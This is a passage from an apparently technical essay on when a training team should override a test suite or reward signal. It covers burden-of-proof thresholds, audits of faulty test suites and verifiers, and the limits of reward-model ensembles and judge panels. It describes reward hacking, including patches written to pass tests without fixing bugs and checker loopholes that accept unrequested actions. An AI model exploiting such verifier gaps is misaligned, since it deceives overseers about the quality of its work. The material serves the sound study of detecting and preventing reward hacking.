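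With the same figures, the loss from throwing out a valid will is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 and the loss from upholding an invalid one is 0.31, so the cost formula gives a best threshold of 69%. When G is 1 and B is 0, the threshold is 1 − I, the chance that the fallback fails to match the author's wishes. In training, a standard replacement that matched designer intent 90% of the time, whether or not the original suite was sound, would lower the threshold to 10%.

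Vars treats an earlier will as a different kind of fallback. If the later will is valid, the earlier one is out of date, but if the later will is invalid, the earlier one probably still reflects what the person wanted. The two mistakes are then about equally bad, and he suggests that a preponderance of the evidence should be enough. Restoring the previous version of a test suite is quite similar when the latest revision is suspected of introducing the fault.

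One of the model's ten assumptions, the even spread, is almost certainly false, since most people who make wills have capacity, but correcting it strengthens his conclusion. The assumption that each outcome is a complete success or a complete failure poses a greater risk to that conclusion. Many people leave everything to a spouse, while the default rules would divide the estate between the spouse and other relatives. If they would regard that division as half right, I rises from 0.31 to 0.53, and the lower standard is better unless invalid wills also get substantial partial credit. The same question arises with test suites, because a suite that wrongly rejects one unusual solution may classify every other program correctly.

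Vars also assumes that every dispute reaches a verdict, although only about 1% of wills are contested. The estate usually pays to defend the will, which helps its defenders hold out for better settlements. In practice, a contestant facing a 50% standard might need a case that is 60% likely to be right to get anything. Adding ten points to each standard moves preponderance closer to the ideal 69% and clear and convincing evidence further from it. If reporting a bad suite takes a reviewer half a day, a stated threshold of 75% may likewise be higher in practice.

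The legal scholar Alex Stein argues that preponderance should be the rule unless there is an unequivocal reason not to use it, because it minimizes the number of errors. Vars replies that the cost of errors matters more than their number, but he accepts preponderance as a default when the costs are about equal or unknown. A team that wants to use 75% without estimating any costs therefore has to justify departing from that default. Its best argument is probably that people who override an objective tend to overestimate how well they understand the designer, but that is a reason to correct their probabilities before choosing a threshold.

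### How a threshold changes behavior

The cost formula treats the set of cases as fixed. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow objects that a legal standard also changes what people do before they get to court. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people worry about being held liable by mistake. The best threshold balances the harm avoided by deterrence against the benefits lost when people give up harmless activities. Neither quantity depends on whether a particular defendant probably did what the plaintiff claims.

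Two areas of law can therefore need different thresholds even if wrong decisions do the same harm in both. Courts should demand very strong evidence when harmful acts are hard to deter and many useful activities are easy to discourage. If the harm is severe and easy to deter, and little useful activity is at risk, weak evidence may be enough.

A stricter standard can even increase the number of mistaken findings. Suppose the coding run has 200 bad suites, and each one leads the team to investigate ten sound suites by the same contractor. If the team wrongly withdraws 2% of those 2,000 sound suites, it makes 40 mistakes. A stricter standard cuts the rate to 1.5%, but contractors expect fewer withdrawals and check their work less carefully, so the number of bad suites doubles to 400. The team then investigates 4,000 sound suites and wrongly withdraws 60.

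The right threshold also depends on how cases come to light. Kaplow's formal model in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* gives different results for investigations that follow a known harm and for random audits. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, an economic analysis, argues that the common-law standard of proof does not minimize expected error but may give people the strongest incentives to behave well.

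The objection is convincing for lawsuits about past conduct, but Kaplow does not apply it to decisions that only control what happens next, such as a regulator's approval of a drug. For those, he accepts the rule based on probabilities and costs. When a decision both judges past conduct and controls future conduct, he would add the effects on earlier behavior to the effects on future conduct.

Most overrides resemble drug approval, because ignoring a program affects what the policy learns from it and punishes nobody. Withdrawing a task is a mixed case if its author loses money or reputation, since she may then test her suites more carefully or avoid unusual problems. The policy may also adapt to the threshold, which calls for separate safeguards. The cost formula is therefore a good starting point, but a team should also watch whether the share of bad suites among new tasks changes after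 it sets a threshold.

### Requiring enough data

The formula also assumes that the team knows p, but in practice the team can only estimate it. Suppose a detector and a reviewer both dispute a suite, and nine of the ten earlier suites with the same combination of complaints turned out to be faulty. The team would estimate p at 90%, well above a threshold of 75%, but with only ten cases the true value could be below the threshold.

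To deal with this, a second condition requires a lower confidence bound on the posterior to exceed the threshold as well. The 95% lower bound is the smallest true rate at which a record this good would still occur 5% of the time. For a record of nine out of ten, the bound is about 61%, so the override fails. For 90 out of 100, the estimate is still 90%, but the bound is about 84%, so the override passes. The idea has a precedent in legal scholarship. Vars cites a 1985 article by Neil Cohen that argues for using confidence intervals to quantify standards of proof.

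A good objection to this condition is that a team that had to decide immediately should use its best single estimate of the probability, however uncertain. If the team initially considers every fault rate equally likely, nine faults in ten cases give an estimate of 83%, which justifies an override at a cost ratio of 3 to 1. A team that insists on the lower bound will miss some overrides that would have been worthwhile on average.

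The condition makes more sense when the team can wait and gather more cases. It also guards against high fault rates that arise by chance. If a team tracks 50 combinations of complaints, each with a true fault rate of 60% and ten past cases, about two will show nine or more faults by luck, and those two will look like the best grounds for an override.

Requiring the lower bound to exceed the threshold is less suitable for emergency stops. Suppose that one of five past alarms about a shared verifier was genuine. The estimated probability that a new alarm is genuine is 20%, far above the 5% threshold for stopping the run, but the lower bound is only 1%. If the team required the bound to exceed 5%, it would continue the run at an expected cost of 320,000 units, compared with 64,000 for stopping it. In such cases, the team should act on the estimate.

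A lower bound also can't replace examining the individual case. If the team had checked 1,000 of a contractor's suites and found 800 faulty, the lower bound on the chance that the next one is faulty would be about 78%. That exceeds a 75% threshold before anyone has read the new suite, so the team still needs to read it, run it against a known correct solution and ask the designer what she meant.

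## Measuring how often the objective is really wrong

The 2% base rate in the coding run is an assumption, and every posterior in the example depends on it. A team can instead estimate the rate by auditing a sample of cases for specification errors. Published audits report rates from about 5% to nearly 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted as an error, so a team has to decide what to count before it starts.

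### Choosing what to count

The coding run has at least three populations worth auditing: the 10,000 test suites, the programs that earned reward, and the cases that a detector or reviewer flagged. The team can use the share of faulty suites when deciding whether to withdraw tasks, and the share of rewarded programs that are wrong when deciding whether to change rewards. The share of flags that are correct measures how far the team can trust a flag, but it gives no information about faults that nobody flagged.

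*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected four answers from a language model to each of more than 250,000 math problems. A widely used checker rejected 226,000 of the properly formatted answers, but 87,000 of those, or 38.5%, were correct. Differences in language, formatting and notation caused most of the mistakes. The checker rejected a correct answer on 42.1% of the problems in the sample. The model wrote over a million answers in total, so the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers were less than 9% of its output.

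A sample of rejected answers cannot show how often a checker accepts wrong ones. This is probably a minor problem for a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 competition problems in which such a checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. On the same benchmark, a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so auditing only its rejections would miss the higher of its two error rates.

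### Drawing the sample

If the team checked 200 suites at random and found 4 faulty, it would estimate the rate at 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 5.0%. Finding 20 in 1,000 would narrow the interval to 1.2% to 3.1%. Even if the team found no faults in 200, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

Careful checking takes time. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. That averages about 33 minutes per task across all 731. At the same pace, 1,000 suites would take roughly 550 hours, although an audit without repairs should be faster.

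Programs written for the same task tend to be right or wrong together, which limits what an auditor learns from reading several of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among verifier failures on eight answers to one prompt. In general, n answers with correlation r carry as much information as n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r] independent ones, so these eight are equivalent to 8 ÷ 4.71, or about 1.7. An auditor who can read 800 programs should therefore read one from each of 800 tasks instead of all eight from 100 tasks.

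With a simple random sample, the team spends most of its effort checking sound suites. It can save time by checking a larger share of flagged suites than of unflagged ones, provided that it weights the two groups by size. Suppose a detector flags 670 suites, and the team finds that 180 of them are faulty. It then checks 300 of the 9,330 unflagged suites at random and finds one more. That one represents about 31 faulty suites in the unflagged group, so the estimated total is 211, or 2.1%. This estimate is still rough, because finding one faulty suite in 300 is consistent with anywhere from one to about 170 in the unflagged group.

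### Writing rules for the auditors

The measured rate also depends on what auditors count as a fault. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 20 randomly chosen test environments for AI agents, each with its own instructions and automatic checker. One environment (5%) had a wrong expected answer. Six (30%) had either a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format, such as exact spacing that the checker required but the instructions never mentioned. With only 20 cases, the 95% intervals are very wide, 0.1% to 25% for wrong expected answers and 12% to 54% for the broader category.

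When a checker rejects correct content over a spacing requirement that was missing from the instructions, that is usually a specification error, since the designer presumably cared about the content. It is not an error if another program had to read the file and needed that exact spacing. The audit rules should define what counts as evidence of the designer's intent. They should also allow a verdict of "undetermined" when nobody recorded that intent, because forcing a yes or no would hide how often the record is missing.

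These environments had already passed two rounds of screening, so the 5% and 30% describe the faults that screening missed. An automatic check first confirmed that a known solution passed and that doing nothing failed. A separate model then reviewed the 1,102 remaining candidates and rejected 638 (58%). The most common fault it found was that an agent could earn the reward through a shortcut. Running a known correct solution is a necessary check on a test suite, but a suite that passes may still accept bad work.

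### Correcting for the auditors' own errors

Auditors make mistakes too, and when real faults are rare, even a few false alarms can distort the result. Let π be the true rate of faulty suites, s the share of faulty suites that auditors catch, and f the share of sound suites that they wrongly call faulty. The rate they observe, q, mixes correct findings with false ones:

q = s × π + f × (1 − π)

Solving for the true rate gives

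π = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose auditors flag 5% of a random sample of suites as faulty. If they catch 90% of faulty suites and wrongly flag 3% of sound ones, the true rate is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%, and more than half of the suites they flag are sound. If they wrongly flag only 1% of sound suites, the estimated true rate nearly doubles, to about 4.5%.

To measure s, the team can plant known faults in sound suites and count how many the auditors find, although planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. To measure f, the team can ask a second group to investigate a random sample of the auditors' verdicts more thoroughly, including verdicts that a suite was sound.

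### An audit of leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, carried out an unusually thorough audit of apparent conflicts in a real training run. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a small language model on 250 of the problems, in five runs of 400 steps, and rewarded any program that passed the original tests. (In parallel runs the extra tests set the reward instead, which barely changed the model's ability on new problems.)

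Of the programs that earned reward, 2,821 failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all of them under written rules and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. About half of the apparent conflicts therefore did not show that the original objective was at fault.

Many of the remaining conflicts came from defects in the extra tests. One problem asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The expected answers in its extra tests came from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 tests had the wrong answer. For the string "Aaa", the expected answer was 0, but the correct answer is 1. Another problem accepts only whole numbers, but three of its extra tests supplied decimals, and those three tests accounted for all 97 conflicts on that problem.

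In other cases, the extra tests checked for requirements that were not in the problem statement. One problem is to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also applies a condition that is not in the instructions, so a program that follows the instructions fails 38 of the 111 extra tests. Another problem is to decide whether an expression is balanced, and the extra tests include an empty expression, which the problem statement does not mention. That test was the only failure in 60 of the problem's 81 conflicts. Other programs gave correct answers but ran too slowly on the large inputs in the extra tests. On one problem, slow programs made up most of the 78 conflicts, and only two programs were wrong.

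Under the audit's first complete set of rules, 68.84% of the conflicts counted as genuine errors. That figure fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang examined more of the extra tests and added rules for their defects. Two smaller trial audits had already suggested that the labels were unreliable. In one, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. In the other, closer investigation overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was genuinely wrong.

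Zhang trusts the final figure of 47.57% more than the earlier ones because each new rule could only excuse programs, which worked against the paper's claim that the tests had rewarded bad code. That is a good reason to doubt that Zhang inflated the figure, but a weaker reason to think it is exact. Another round of rules might have lowered it again, and rules that can only excuse programs may excuse some bad ones. One person made every final ruling, so there is no second set of human verdicts for comparison. Zhang registered the main training comparison in advance but labels the 47.57% figure exploratory.

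The 95% interval is wide (36.4% to 60.5%) despite the 2,821 cases because conflicts on the same problem tend to have the same cause. Zhang repeated the study with two other small models and found genuine errors in 45.37% of 2,151 conflicts and 62.78% of 2,176. The higher figure comes from the least thoroughly audited of the three models.

The share of conflicts that were genuine errors is much higher when averaged by problem, at 81%, because the false conflicts were concentrated on relatively few problems. On 94.3% of the audited problems, the original tests had accepted at least one wrong program. A conflict was therefore strong evidence that the original tests had a gap somewhere, but much weaker evidence that the particular program was wrong. A team could reasonably use a conflict to flag a test suite for repair without changing any rewards.

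With the values in the earlier example, the team should leave a suspect program out of the update when the probability of a wrong score is between 20% and 75%, and change its reward only above 75%. Zhang's whole interval lies between those thresholds. If the coding run had similar conflicts, failing a second suite would justify leaving a program out, but the team would need more evidence before reducing its reward to 0.

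The audit also gives a rough estimate of how many rewarded programs were wrong overall. About 15% failed the extra tests, and just under half of those were wrong, which puts the total at about 7%. The extra tests also wrongly failed about 8% of the sound programs. The 7% and 8% figures both assume that the extra tests caught every wrong program, which they probably did not.

### Rates from other audits

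Rajan measured how often the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from real software projects, can pass an incorrect patch. A model writes a patch for each bug, and the project's tests grade it. For 49 of the tasks, Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each patch that passed alongside the developers' fix. On 11 tasks (22.4%), a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. With a stronger model writing the patches, the rate rose to 57.8%, so it depends on the model as well as the tests. The 49 tasks came from the start of the dataset and cover only two projects, so they are not a random sample.

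An earlier version of Rajan's paper gave rates of 25% to 28.5% for two benchmarks, which Zhang and Gupta and Joshi both quote. The revised version compares every supposedly wrong patch with the developers' fix. On three tasks, the only successful patches were the correct fix, and counting those tasks would have raised the rate from 22.4% to 28.6%. When Rajan hid the developers' fix from the stronger attacker, 31% of its successful "exploits" were that fix.

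Rajan also examined patches that were included in a coding agent's training data because they passed their tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 60.7% behaved differently from it on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the bug report describes. A model reviewer judged only 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Two reviewers both judged 6.4% to be wrong, and at least one of them judged 10.5% to be wrong, but no human checked the labels. In 15 cases the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did. The same procedure identified 5.4% of 485 patches in a second training set, R2E-Gym, as wrong fixes.

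OpenAI audited benchmarks for broken tasks more generally, and Rajan reports the results. It examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that were hard for models, and concluded that the tests for at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions. It also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the checkers for agents that operate software by adding an unrequested action to correct runs. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, passed 39 of 48 runs in which the final action was repeated. In 33 of those, the repeat added no recorded change, but the other 6 contained a confirmed duplicate, such as a second payment request to the same coworker. WorkArena, which tests agents on business software, passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra form field when its checker ran only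 after submission. Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the checkers' code and says the results do not estimate how common such errors are.

| Audit | Denominator | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 2,821 rewarded programs that failed extra tests | Program is genuinely wrong | 47.57% |
| OpenAI, as Rajan reports | 138 hard SWE-bench Verified problems | Tests reject correct solutions | At least 59.4% |
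| OpenAI, as Rajan reports | SWE-bench Pro tasks | Task is broken | About 30% |
| Rajan | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the fix | 22.4%, or 57.8% with a stronger attacker |
| Rajan | 16 usable R2E-Gym tasks | Same | 2 to 4 tasks |
| Rajan | 873 rewarded patches that differed from the fix | Patch is a wrong fix | 6.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 226,000 rejected math answers | Answer is correct | 38.5% |
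| Huang and colleagues | 20 random agent environments | Wrong expected answer | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Same 20 environments | Wrong answer or unclear format | 30% |
| Abrich | 48 AppWorld runs with a repeated action | Checker accepts a confirmed duplicate | 12.5% |
| Abrich | 36 WorkArena runs with an extra field | Checker accepts the extra change | 100% |

Another team can't assume that any of these figures applies to its own test suites. Rajan's 6.9% and 5.4% and the 7% implied by Zhang's audit come closest to a general rate for rewarded work. Their agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since the tasks, models and methods of judging differ so much.

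### Why selected samples overstate the rate

OpenAI's 59.4% is the highest figure in the table that does not come from a deliberate attack, in large part because OpenAI audited hard problems. Even a good model fails a problem whose tests reject correct solutions, so such problems are overrepresented among the hard ones. The audit found about 82 faulty problems. The overall rate would be 16.4% if the benchmark's other 362 problems were all sound, and 20% if 5% of them were faulty.

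Any selection that favors faulty cases has the same effect. If the team in the coding run audited only the 670 flagged suites, it would find 180 faulty ones and report a rate of 27%, over 13 times the true rate of 2%. The 27% is the correct rate for flagged suites, but the team would be wrong to apply it to suites that the detector did not flag.

Selection can also hide faults. Tests that accept bad work make a problem look easy, so an audit of hard problems will tend to miss those tests. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' 38.5% applies only to answers that the checker rejected. To estimate a rate for all its suites, a team needs to include some that nobody had reason to suspect.

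### Tests that could fail and rewards that did

A checker can have a loophole that agents rarely use. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, Rajan fooled the tests on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. But when a model reviewed 1,344 patches that had passed on the public leaderboard, it judged only 12 wrong, or 0.9%. On the AppWorld tasks with the duplicate loophole, none of Abrich's 13 passing runs by real agents contained a duplicate, although one agent started playing music without being asked.

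The relevant base rate for deciding whether to override one program's reward is the share of rewarded programs that are wrong. The share of test suites that an attacker can fool is more useful for deciding which suites to strengthen. Using that second share as the probability that a particular program cheated would produce many wrong overrides.

The gap between the two rates could narrow as training teaches the policy to use loopholes. It did not in Zhang's main runs, where the share of rewarded programs in conflict stayed close to 15% throughout, but those runs were short and used a small model. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A team should repeat its audit on fresh outputs during training, because a rate measured in the first week may be badly out of date by the end.

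### What a flag is worth at different base rates

Suppose the team improves its detector so that it flags 90% of faulty suites and still flags 5% of sound ones. Its likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18. At a base rate of 2%, 200 of 10,000 suites are faulty. The detector flags 180 of them and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, so 27% of its flags are right. At a base rate of 25%, it would flag 2,250 of the 2,500 faulty suites and 375 of the 7,500 sound ones, so 86% of its flags would be right.

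| Base rate | Share of flags that are right | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 147 |
| 7% | 58% | 40 |
| 25% | 86% | 9 |
| 48% | 94% | 3 |

Raising the probability that a suite is faulty from 2% to 75% means multiplying the odds by 147, from 1:49 to 3:1. A detector that catches 90% of faulty suites could do that alone only if it flagged fewer than about 0.6% of sound ones. At a base rate of 25%, the odds need to rise only by a factor of 9, and the existing detector provides twice that.

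If the team is unsure of the base rate, it is also unsure how much to trust each flag. If its only audit is the one that found 4 faulty suites in 200, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 5.0%. The probability that a suite flagged by the same detector is faulty would then be between about 9% and 49%. Checking more suites at random may therefore improve the team's decisions more than refining the detector.

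A single rate for the whole run also hides large differences between tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and looked for ones that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 problems that had such programs, 45.9% of the programs that later earned reward were in conflict, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. A team could use this check to group its tasks and audit each group separately. However, a clean result on one task can be weak evidence. On a few hard problems, at most four of the 16 programs passed the original tests, and finding no conflict in four programs is consistent with a true rate as high as 60%.

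Using a rate from flagged cases as the starting point risks counting the same evidence twice. Zhang's 47.57% is a posterior, because it applies to programs that have already failed the extra tests. A team that starts from it cannot also treat those failures as new evidence. Getting from 47.57% to 75% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3, but the evidence has to come from another source, such as a person who reads the program and the problem statement.

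## Evidence from reward-model ensembles and panels of model judges

Having a person read every disputed program is slow, so a team may ask other models first, which is cheap. In *SynthAVE*, a preprint from Amazon, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) collected 21 model verdicts on each of 12,726 product listings for $290.50, or about two cents per listing. But models often make the same mistakes, so 21 verdicts can contain much less information than 21 independent ones would.

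A reward-model ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same answers. To make the models differ, a team can train them on different random samples of the human comparisons, use different random seeds, or start from different pretrained models. A judge panel is easier to build because the team only has to send the same question to several existing language models and count their votes.

### Uncertain rewards and wrong objectives

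If an ensemble's members disagree with each other, the reward is uncertain and the team may want to trust it less. The specified objective may be wrong if the members agree with each other but contradict it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) takes the first approach. The method trains several networks to estimate future reward, then discounts the reward when the networks disagree or when simulated human annotators do. The preprint reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in simple test environments. However, the method assumes that rewards are badly wrong only where uncertainty is high, which would be false if every network shared the same error.

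Disagreement among the members doesn't show that the objective is wrong. Suppose a program passes its test suite and nine judges split five to four on whether it is correct. At least four judges have made a mistake, but the suite may be fine and the problem hard to read. If such splits are equally common on faulty and sound suites, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability that the suite is faulty stays at the 2% base rate. Even if they are twice as common on faulty suites, it rises only to about 4%. A unanimous rejection of a program that the suite accepts is much better evidence, because it directly contradicts the suite's result.

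### Combining the scores

In 2024, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores of a reward-model ensemble: taking the mean, taking the lowest score (worst-case aggregation), and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean (uncertainty-weighted aggregation). The two cautious rules reduced reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because every member scored some bad responses too highly.

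Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Their preprint is purely theoretical. It imagines an adversary who can shift weight toward the lowest scores but pays a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The lowest value that the adversary can reach, counting the penalty, is

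effective reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−score ÷ β))

When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything and the formula gives the mean score. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule.

Suppose five reward models score an answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, so the mean is 7 and the sample variance is 5.

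| β | Full formula | Mean − variance ÷ 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.98 | 6.98 |
| 5 | 6.52 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 4.50 |
| 0.4 | 3.64 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the uncertainty-weighted rule gives a reward far below every member's score. Small ensembles also give unreliable variance estimates, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

If all five models wrongly score a bad answer 8, every rule returns 8. The value of β makes no difference because the formula measures uncertainty by the spread of the scores, and identical scores have no spread.

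Using an ensemble counts as an override only when the team uses it to depart from some other objective, such as a test suite. If the team trains on the ensemble's combined score from the start, that score is the specified objective, so there is no override.

### Counting effective votes

Correlated judges are worth fewer independent ones, and the formula for how many is the one that applied earlier to programs written for the same task. Suppose k judges each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error adds up k individual variances and k(k − 1) covariances, then divides by k²:

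variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] ÷ k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

m = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Five judges with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.9, independent votes. As more such judges are added, the equivalent number of votes approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so it can never exceed 2.5.

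In the preprint *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven developers. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about how short statements relate, such as whether one implies or contradicts another. A hundred people had labeled each question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers.

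Scarinci and colleagues paired each of seven models with three prompts, giving 21 configurations. Each configuration judged whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish, contradicted it or left it unknown. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

| Panel and task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
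|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main dataset | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second dataset | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, third dataset | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

Kohli's panel was not meaningfully better than its best member, and on three of the four tasks it was worse. Scarinci and colleagues' panel beat its best member by three points. That comparison is probably biased toward the panel, because the reference answers include labels that nobody checked after the panel had agreed with them.

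Some of the correlation might arise because certain questions are hard for all the judges. Kohli simulated judges that had the same error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 72% for the real panel, and shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap. But the simulation measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and models may find different questions hard.

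A more serious objection is that many of the questions have no clear answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on the answer to only 179 of the 1,000 main questions. Even on those 179, the panel was worth just 2.67 votes.

Better voting rules did little to help. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's pattern of errors. The best stable method closed about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

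### When a panel contradicts the label

Scarinci and colleagues' study most closely resembles the decision a training team faces. An automated process had assigned a label to each listing, much as a test suite assigns a reward, and a majority of the panel disagreed with 1,416 of those labels. An expert found that 946 of the 1,416 (66.8%) were wrong.

A likelihood ratio also requires an estimate of the errors that the panel missed. The researchers used a sample of the 11,310 labels that the panel had accepted to estimate that 2.37% were wrong, or about 268. The majority therefore contradicted 946 of roughly 1,214 wrong labels (78%) and 470 of roughly 11,512 right ones (4.1%). Dividing 78% by 4.1% gives a likelihood ratio of about 19. The preprint also reports 98% precision at detecting bad labels, which doesn't fit its own counts.

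The panel was less reliable at choosing replacement labels. Its label was right in only 786 of the 1,416 disputes, or 55.5%. In another 160, both labels were wrong, so the panel correctly detected an error but would have replaced it with another.

These figures depend on a single expert, who settled all the disputes. A second expert checked a sample of the labels the panel had accepted, but none of the disputed ones.

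### Why agreement can hide a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share. The argument in their preprint starts by splitting each judge's score into parts:

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

(The full version adds a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect which answer wins.) Averaging k judges shrinks the individual errors but leaves the shared one untouched. If the errors are independent of each other,

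variance of the panel's error = shared variance + individual variance ÷ k

Disagreement is the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean. The shared error raises every score and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels:

expected disagreement = individual variance × (k − 1) ÷ k

A team that trusts the panel with less disagreement can choose the worse one. For example, if a panel of five has an individual variance of 4 and no shared error, its expected disagreement is 3.2 and the variance of the panel's error is 0.8. If a second panel of five has a shared variance of 3.9 and an individual variance of 0.1, its expected disagreement is only 0.08, but the variance of the panel's error is 3.92, almost five times as high.

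More sophisticated analysis of the scores can't by itself reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all score an answer 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 5. Telling these cases apart requires either strong assumptions about the errors or an anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as an exact answer check or a person's verdict.

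The anchor can also be wrong, and a team that compares its panel with only one noisy anchor cannot tell the anchor's errors from errors shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can remove this distortion, but only if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. Two reward models from different families would be a poor choice. When the researchers tried such a pair, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

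### How selection magnifies the error

A shared error does more damage when something searches for high scores. Suppose a policy writes K answers and keeps the one that the panel scores highest. That answer may win because it is good or because the panel overrates it, and more candidates mean more chances to find one that the panel badly overrates. Leaving aside the constant for each prompt, Afrin and Shihab prove that

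average overstatement ≤ √(2 × v × ln K)

where v is the variance of the panel's error if that error is normally distributed. When v is 1, the limit is 1.2 points for 2 candidates, 2.6 for 32 and 3.7 for 1,000. Adding judges lowers v only until the shared variance is all that remains. Beyond that point, the limit is the standard deviation of the shared error times √(2 ln K), however large the panel.

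This is an upper limit, so the actual overstatement need not grow at that rate. In the researchers' simulations, it never exceeded 56% of the limit. The result is also about choosing among answers, whereas training changes the policy itself. The proof covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the panel's errors stay within the same limits throughout. The researchers say it doesn't cover a policy in training when the errors exceed those limits.

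In their test with real reward models, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 math problems, and five reward models scored them. Compared with using one reward model at a time, averaging all five reduced overstatement and added 2.8 percentage points to the share of test problems on which the top-scoring answer was correct. But the top-scoring answer under averaging was still correct on only 10% of the test problems, although 41% of all 320 problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the other aggregation rules was measurably better for choosing correct answers.

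*Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), reports that keeping a policy close to familiar answers before training it on an ensemble's reward can increase reward hacking. This step might otherwise be a precaution if ensembles fail on unusual answers. The researchers first trained a language model on a fixed set of AI-generated preferences between answers, at three levels of a penalty for departing from its original behavior. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models and compared that score with accuracy on math problems. Their measure of reward hacking was 31.1 at the lowest penalty, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

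The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, so they can't support the paper's claim of statistical significance. The measure also ignores periods when the ensemble's score lagged behind accuracy, and the run with the lowest penalty had by far the largest swings in that direction. The proposed explanation is that a higher penalty makes the model's output less varied, but the paper's proof implies the opposite, and the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions. The result only justifies testing whether conservative early training helps.

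### Whether more diverse judges solve the problem

The judges may have been too similar, and some evidence supports this explanation. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onward than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In Scarinci and colleagues' panel, the average error correlation was 0.53 between two configurations of the same model and 0.34 between different models. Average accuracy was 91.8% for three models with one prompt each and 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

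Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect, though. Even a correlation of 0.34 between judges limits a panel of any size to 2.9 effective votes. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the number, to 1.94.

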